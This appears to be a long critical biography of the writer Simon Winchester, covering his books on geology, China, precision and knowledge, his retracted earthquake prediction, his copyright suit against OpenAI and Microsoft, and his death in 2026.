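Torrens gives a less dramatic but better explanation. The immediate cause of the imprisonment was a bad investment in a quarry. Torrens (2015) traced the longer history in a conference paper, *William Smith (1769-1839)'s Searches for a Money-Earning Career to 1820*. Smith had taken out a mortgage near Bath while he had a regular salary, then lost his canal job in 1799. Clients often failed to pay him during the war with France, other people's bankruptcies delayed his publications, and the government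 did not support this kind of work. Smith also procrastinated, as even his devoted nephew admitted. A richer man could have survived all this, so class mattered in that sense, but Winchester meant a campaign by snobs, who had nothing to do with most of Smith's debts.

### The hors d'oeuvre and the main dish

Hugh Torrens of Keele University knew more about Smith than anyone, and was already working on a long biography of him when Winchester began his book. Torrens helped Winchester, although he thought it "ridiculous" that a journalist should take on such a project. According to Publishers Weekly, Torrens lost his contract with Harvard University Press after American publishers heard that Winchester's book was coming.

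Winchester said he was sorry and that he had meant his book as the "hors d'oeuvre" to Torrens's "main dish". He had also used this phrase in the book, where he acknowledged Torrens's help. In a review titled *The Map That Changed the World*, Foreman thought this humility admirable and "probably warranted".

Torrens's full biography of Smith never appeared. *Final List of Publications by H.S. Torrens, 1964 to 2025* includes a long introduction to a reprint of the memoir of Smith by his nephew, a 46-page paper on Smith's finances up to 1820, and many shorter pieces. Blaming Winchester alone would be unfair, since Harvard made the decision and scholars fail to finish big biographies for many reasons. Still, Winchester had accepted Torrens's help and then unintentionally spoiled the market for his book, and he lost nothing by apologizing. General readers have been left with Winchester's version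 of Smith, because the corrections are in journals.

### Krakatoa

*Krakatoa* (2003) combined geology with colonial history. The volcano stood in the strait between Java and Sumatra, in what was then the Dutch East Indies. One of the Earth's plates slides under another there, and water from the sinking plate helps melt the hot rock above it. After three months of smaller eruptions, Krakatoa exploded on the morning of 27 August 1883. People heard it on Rodrigues, an island nearly 3,000 miles away across the Indian Ocean. Most of the mountain collapsed into the sea, and waves more than 100 feet high swept away towns and villages on both coasts. The official death toll was 36,417, and the waves killed the great majority.

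Winchester was most interested in how quickly news of the Krakatoa eruption spread. Undersea cables had linked Java to Europe since the early 1870s, and newspapers in London and Boston had the first reports within about a day. He told Powell's that it was the first major disaster since the laying of the submarine telegraph, "so the whole world knew about it instantly", but there had been others. London had read about the Chicago fire of 1871 by cable, and a cyclone in Bengal killed perhaps 200,000 people in 1876, six years after Britain and India were connected. Krakatoa was different because people far away could also observe its effects. Barometers around the world recorded the pressure wave, dust coloured the sunsets for months, and people knew the cause because of the telegraph.

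Winchester's boldest argument is that the eruption fed Islamic resistance to Dutch rule. The waves had devastated Banten, the devout western end of Java. Preachers there explained the disaster as God's punishment for submitting to infidels. In July 1888, rebels led by Muslim teachers attacked the town of Cilegon and killed Dutch and Javanese officials, but soldiers soon put down the rising.

The standard history is *The Peasants' Revolt of Banten in 1888* (1966) by the Indonesian historian Sartono Kartodirdjo. He included the eruption among the causes, but as one of several misfortunes, after a cattle plague and an epidemic of fever. People in Banten also resented Dutch taxes and the loss of their old sultanate, and they had rebelled several times earlier in the century. The religious revival also began before the eruption. Its most influential preacher, Haji Abdul Karim, already had a large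 following when he left for Mecca in 1876. In Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, Muslims had been fighting the Dutch since 1873. The eruption probably won the preachers some listeners and made their warnings easier to believe, but it's much harder to show that there would have been no revolt without it.

### San Francisco and the next great earthquake

*A Crack in the Edge of the World* (2005) treats the San Francisco earthquake of 18 April 1906 much as *Krakatoa* treated the eruption. Winchester explains the San Andreas Fault, where the Pacific and North American plates grind past each other, and describes how shaking and then fire ruined the city. He again looks for a religious consequence, suggesting that the earthquake helped the young Pentecostal movement in Los Angeles to grow. The timing is suggestive, but the movement had already begun to attract attention, since the Los Angeles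 Times printed its first report on the revival on the morning of the earthquake.

These books led editors to turn to Winchester when they wanted someone to write about earthquakes. On 11 March 2011 a huge earthquake struck Japan, and two days later Newsweek published his article "The Scariest Earthquake Is Yet to Come". Petley (2011), in *AGU 2*, quoted the central passage, in which Winchester wrote that a great earthquake on one side of a tectonic plate is often followed, weeks or months later, by another on the far side, as if the Earth were "a great brass bell". He wrote that earthquakes in Chile, New Zealand and Japan had now affected three corners of the Pacific Plate, which "leaves just one corner unaffected", the one at San Francisco.

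The geography is questionable, because the Chilean earthquake happened where a different plate, the Nazca, dives under South America. That earthquake, at magnitude 8.8, also released several thousand times more energy than the New Zealand one, at 6.3. Winchester conceded that no hard evidence explained why earthquakes cluster in this way, but scientists had not established that they do.

In Scientific American's *Earthquake triggering, and why we don't know where the next big one will strike*, the earthquake scientist Christie Rowe agreed with Winchester that San Francisco was in great danger but rejected nearly everything else he argued. Distant earthquakes can trigger small ones, as when waves from a 2002 earthquake in Alaska set off a flurry at Yellowstone within minutes of arriving. But there had been only 82 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more since 1900, too few to reveal a worldwide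 pattern, and Rowe compared Winchester's reasoning to calling a coin weighted after a handful of flips. She wrote that one could just as well argue that the movement in Japan had relieved the strain on the San Andreas.

Statisticians soon tested the general idea. Andrew Michael's *Random variability explains apparent global clustering of large earthquakes* (2011) compared the record of earthquakes of magnitude 7 and above since 1900 with a simple model in which earthquakes happen at random at a constant rate and set off aftershocks nearby. He could not reject that model. Peter Shearer and Philip Stark's *Global risk of big earthquakes has not recently increased* found that the rate of the very largest earthquakes had been at a record high since about 2004, but it had been almost as high before, and the rate of smaller ones was near its average.

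Winchester addressed the American Geophysical Union in San Francisco in December 2011. He talked for nearly an hour about the Atlantic before discussing his Newsweek article on earthquakes. Live Science's *Science Journalist Apologizes for Newsweek Quake Article* (2011) reported that he said Newsweek had phoned to ask for 900 words in about 90 minutes, and that he was "sincerely sorry for getting it wrong". At a press conference afterwards he took some of this back, saying that with more time he would probably have written much the same thing, but with caveats, and would have told readers that it was "my eccentric belief based on little evidence".

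## Life in the United States and the later books, 2001 to 2026

### Sandisfield and American citizenship

Winchester had been an American citizen for five months when he apologised to the geophysicists in San Francisco. He had moved from Hong Kong to New York in 1997, and in 2001 he took a small farm at Sandisfield, a town of fewer than 1,000 people in the Berkshire hills of western Massachusetts. For a time he lived in both places, according to BookBrowse. A 2006 photograph that NPR used with Simon's tribute shows Winchester at the farm with a 1914 Royal typewriter.

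Winchester received the OBE (Officer of the Order of the British Empire) in the 2006 New Year Honours for his journalism and books. In October 2009 his old Oxford college, St Catherine's, elected him an honorary fellow. The Royal Canadian Geographical Society gave him its Lawrence J. Burpee Medal in 2016.

He took the oath of citizenship on 4 July 2011 in Boston aboard USS Constitution, a warship famous for defeating British frigates in the War of 1812. Newsweek had published his essay on becoming an American the week before. In the preface to *The Men Who United the States* (2013), he wrote that he had dreamed of becoming a citizen for half a century, which dates the wish to the year he spent hitchhiking around the country before Oxford. Carnegie Corporation put him on its 2011 list of "Great Immigrants".

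In the small town of Sandisfield, he founded a local newspaper, the Sandisfield Times, and worked as both its editor and a reporter. He had started out in journalism on a regional paper in Newcastle.

### Needham's question

*The Man Who Loved China* (2008) is a biography of Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist who fell in love with a visiting Chinese scientist, Lu Gwei-djen, in the 1930s and learned her language. The British government sent him to China during the Second World War to help its universities, and he came home with a huge collection of books and notes. In 1954 he published the first volume of *Science and Civilisation in China*, a series that other scholars have continued since his death in 1995.

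Needham showed that the Chinese had printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass well before Europeans did. (The British edition of Winchester's book is called *Bomb, Book and Compass*.) This raised what historians call the Needham question of why modern science arose in Europe when China had been so far ahead. Winchester reviews the usual answers, which are that the imperial examinations drew clever men into the civil service, that merchants had little power, and that a single empire had no neighbours to compete with as France competed with England. Like Needham, he does not settle on one.

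Nathan Sivin, a historian of Chinese science who had worked with Needham, thought it was a bad question. He argued in 1982 that asking why something did not happen in history is like asking why your name is not on page three of today's newspaper. The comparison is a little unfair, because China's early lead is a reason for surprise, while nobody expects to be in the newspaper. But Sivin was right that the question treats Europe's path as the normal one. The question suited Winchester, who needed a puzzle to connect the events of Needham's life, though the account of that life is the better part of the book.

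He also returned to the Pacific, although his earlier book about it, *Pacific Rising*, had sold poorly. For *Pacific* (2015) he picked ten episodes since 1950, including the atomic tests in the Marshall Islands and the spread of the transistor radio, and gave each a chapter. Unlike *Pacific Rising*, the book did not need a thesis about a new civilisation. *Land* (2021), a history of ownership, starts with the 123 acres of hillside he had bought in Dutchess County, New York.

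### *The Perfectionists*

*The Perfectionists* (2018) opens with Winchester's father, an engineer, showing him a box of gauge blocks, pieces of steel so flat that two of them cling together and have to be slid apart. Colin Povey, a reader and scientific glassblower in Florida, gave Winchester the idea for the book when he wrote to suggest a history of precision. The British edition is called *Exactly*.

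The central idea is tolerance, the amount by which a part may differ from its specified size. Winchester's first main example is the steam engine. James Watt had a good design by 1769, but steam escaped around the piston because nobody could make a large cylinder that was truly round. Workmen bored out a rough iron casting with a cutter on the end of a long bar, and the cutter drifted off line. John Wilkinson, an ironmaster who had found a better way to bore cannon, ran a stiff bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends, which kept the cutter moving in a straight line.

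Watt's partner Matthew Boulton reported in 1776 that a Wilkinson cylinder 50 inches across "doth not err the thickness of an old shilling in any part". Winchester takes this as a tolerance of a tenth of an inch, or one part in 500. That is crude by later standards. A gap of a tenth of an inch all the way round a 50-inch piston has an area of nearly 16 square inches, as much as a hole four and a half inches wide. But the tolerance mattered a great deal, because workmen could pack a gap that narrow with hemp. Wilkinson may have done better than Winchester allows, since a shilling of the period weighed about six grams and was about an inch across, which makes it nearer a twentieth of an inch thick.

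Later chapters follow tolerances as they shrink, and Winchester argues that modern industry depends on this. Suppose a shaft has to turn in a hole. The shaft should measure 1.000 inch and the hole 1.005 inches, and the factory keeps both within two thousandths of an inch of those sizes. The thickest shaft is then 1.002 inches and the narrowest hole 1.003, so any shaft fits any hole. If the tolerance is five thousandths, the thickest shaft is 1.005 inches and the narrowest hole 1.000, so some parts have to be filed by hand to fit.

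This explains his best comparison, between Rolls-Royce and Ford. Ford depended more on precision, though most people would guess that the more expensive car needed it more. Rolls-Royce employed craftsmen who could adjust each part until it fitted, while Henry Ford's assembly line would stop if a part did not fit at once. Precision also let Ford sell cars cheaply. Winchester finds the same pattern at Portsmouth, where from the early 1800s the navy used machines to make pulley blocks for its ships. Ten unskilled men could do the work of 110 skilled ones, which helped the navy but hurt the skilled workers it no longer needed.

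Winchester carefully distinguishes precision from accuracy, and the Hubble Space Telescope illustrates the difference. Its makers polished the main mirror extremely smooth but to slightly the wrong shape, because the instrument they used to check it had a lens 1.3 millimetres out of place. Astronauts had to fit corrective optics in 1993.

Winchester also wondered whether people were now making things that left too little room for human error. He describes how an engine on a Qantas airliner blew apart shortly after take-off from Singapore in November 2010 because one small oil pipe had been drilled off-centre, leaving its wall too thin on one side. The aircraft landed safely. The last chapter is set in Japan, where he admires craftsmen who work in lacquer and bamboo, and the watch company Seiko, which makes both quartz watches and hand-assembled mechanical ones. He asks whether the love of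 exactness has made people undervalue things that are not exact. The chapter is attractive, but he never says what anyone should give up.

The structural engineer Roma Agrawal praised the book for making readers think about objects they take for granted. However, its sequence of shrinking numbers mixes two kinds of measurement. Wilkinson's shilling was an error in a piece of iron, whereas the last figure is the smallest movement that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, can detect, which is far smaller than a proton.

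### *Knowing What We Know*

In 2001, the year his book on William Smith came out, Winchester attacked Roget's Thesaurus in The Atlantic as a "calculator for the lexically lazy". A thesaurus lists words of similar meaning without defining them, so a student looking for a grander word than "big" can copy one without knowing how it differs from the others. The OED, the subject of Winchester's recent bestseller, defines words and traces their history.

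*Knowing What We Know* (2023) extends this worry to almost everything. Most of the book is a history of how people have passed on knowledge, from Babylonian clay tablets through schools, libraries, printing, encyclopedias, museums, newspapers and broadcasting to Google and Wikipedia. Winchester then asks what happens to minds that no longer need to do arithmetic, read maps or remember facts. He thinks wisdom grows out of knowledge a person has absorbed, so he fears that if machines do all this and begin to reason too, there may be nobody left who is wise. He also gives a hopeful answer, that people freed from these chores might have more time to think, as ancient philosophers did.

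A review quoted in the book's publicity praised it as a "delightful compendium of the kind of facts you immediately want to share". But a compendium is a poor way to answer a question about what machines do to the mind. Researchers have tested some parts of that question separately.

The evidence for his fears is weakest for arithmetic. In 2003 Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils who used them in both lessons and tests improved at calculation and problem-solving. The evidence is stronger for map-reading. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 drivers for a 2020 paper and found that those who had relied more on satellite navigation had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. When they retested 13 of the drivers three years later, the heaviest users had declined most, but the sample was very small. For facts, Betsy Sparrow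 and colleagues reported in 2011 that people remembered trivia less well if they expected a computer to save it, but another team later failed to reproduce one of the paper's experiments.

So the loss seems to depend on the skill and on how people use the machine. Winchester thought the thesaurus was bad for the mind and complained that its users chose words blindly. A chatbot chooses the words for them and writes the rest of the sentence too, so he had good reason to be alarmed by it.

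### The suit against OpenAI and Microsoft

Eight months after the book appeared, Winchester joined a lawsuit over how such chatbots are made. The journalist Julian Sancton had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York in November 2023. On 19 December Winchester and ten others joined him in Alter, Bird, Branch and colleagues' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), among them Stacy Schiff, the biographer of Cleopatra, and Kai Bird, co-author of the life of Oppenheimer. They proposed a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of many people with the same grievance. The class would cover owners of registered copyrights in nonfiction books, excluding reference works, that the companies had used for training.

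The plaintiffs described training as a fill-in-the-blank quiz. The program receives part of a passage, predicts what comes next, compares its prediction with the real text and adjusts itself, repeating this millions or billions of times. The companies must first copy the text for training. The plaintiffs said that two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, made up about 15 percent of the material for GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT. They also accused Microsoft of infringement because it built and ran the supercomputer. They asked for damages and a permanent injunction.

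OpenAI had not published a list of the books it trained on, so the evidence that they included Winchester's was circumstantial. At least eleven of his books, including *The Professor and the Madman* and *Krakatoa*, were in Books3, a collection that an independent developer had assembled from pirated copies to imitate what OpenAI was thought to have. The plaintiffs reasonably inferred that OpenAI's Books2, which was similar in size, probably came from similar sites. Their other evidence was weaker. They said ChatGPT could summarize Winchester's books accurately "only because" it had trained on them, but it could also have drawn on the hundreds of reviews and summaries of a bestseller that appear online. ChatGPT had also told someone that Sancton's book was in its training data, but chatbots' statements about their own training are unreliable.

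OpenAI relies on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. It argues that training extracts patterns from books to make something new. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much was taken and the effect on the market. The authors replied that human readers at least buy their books or borrow them from libraries that bought them, and that OpenAI was already paying the Associated Press for its material, so a market for licences existed.

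Copyright does not protect facts, which is a particular difficulty for nonfiction writers. Winchester had benefited from this himself, since he was free to take up Dr Minor's story after reading Green's footnote and to use what Torrens had discovered about Smith. The plaintiffs therefore claimed copyright in the writing itself, including the choice and order of words and the "arrangement and organization of facts". The arrangement is a large part of what Winchester contributed to a book like *The Professor and the Madman*, in which he tells a false story first and corrects it much later.

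The court combined the suit with a case brought by the Authors Guild and a group of novelists, and in April 2025 a judicial panel sent related cases from California to the same New York judge, Sidney Stein. That October Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's answers, as well as its training, infringed their copyrights. He thought a jury could find that some of ChatGPT's detailed summaries were too close to the originals.

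Two California judges had meanwhile ruled on fair use in cases against other companies. In June 2025 William Alsup decided that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not build a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors and publishers 1.5 billion dollars, or about 3,000 dollars a book. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days after Alsup's decision, but wrote that authors with better evidence of harm to their sales might often win. Neither decision binds Stein, but Alsup's suggests that the allegation about pirated copies, which takes up only a few pages of *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, could be worth more to the authors than their larger argument about machines that imitate human prose.

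Winchester's death does not end the case, which has many other plaintiffs. Copyright passes to an author's heirs, and federal rules let an estate ask to take a dead plaintiff's place.

### *The Breath of the Gods* and the obituaries

Winchester's last book, *The Breath of the Gods* (2025), is a history of the wind. It covers the damage wind does in hurricanes, tornadoes and fires, and its use as a source of clean power. He was interested in predictions that winds would get stronger. But average wind speeds over land fell for about thirty years from 1980, which scientists call "global stilling", and only began to rise again around 2010. The rise benefits turbine owners, but a decade or so is a short period on which to base a forecast, as he had learned with earthquakes.

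He was still working as a journalist at 81, when UnHerd published his essay on Britain and America, "How the Special Relationship lost its passion", on 27 April 2026. His wife, Setsuko Sato, told the press that he died at home in Sandisfield on 3 November.

The headline of Alan Cowell's obituary in The New York Times described Winchester as the author of *The Professor and the Madman*, while the headline in The Times of London called him a "journalist turned author". Jonathan Burnham of Harper, his American publisher, told Shelf Awareness that he was "a mesmerizing raconteur, a polymath" and an intrepid war correspondent. Burnham had a commercial interest in praising him, but even critics of Winchester's science had rarely complained that he was dull.

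In Italy, Il Post's *È morto a 82 anni lo scrittore Simon Winchester* (2026) described *The Professor and the Madman* as a novel based on a true story. It also repeated the legend that for years nobody at Oxford, not even Murray, had known who Minor was, without mentioning that Winchester had corrected it.
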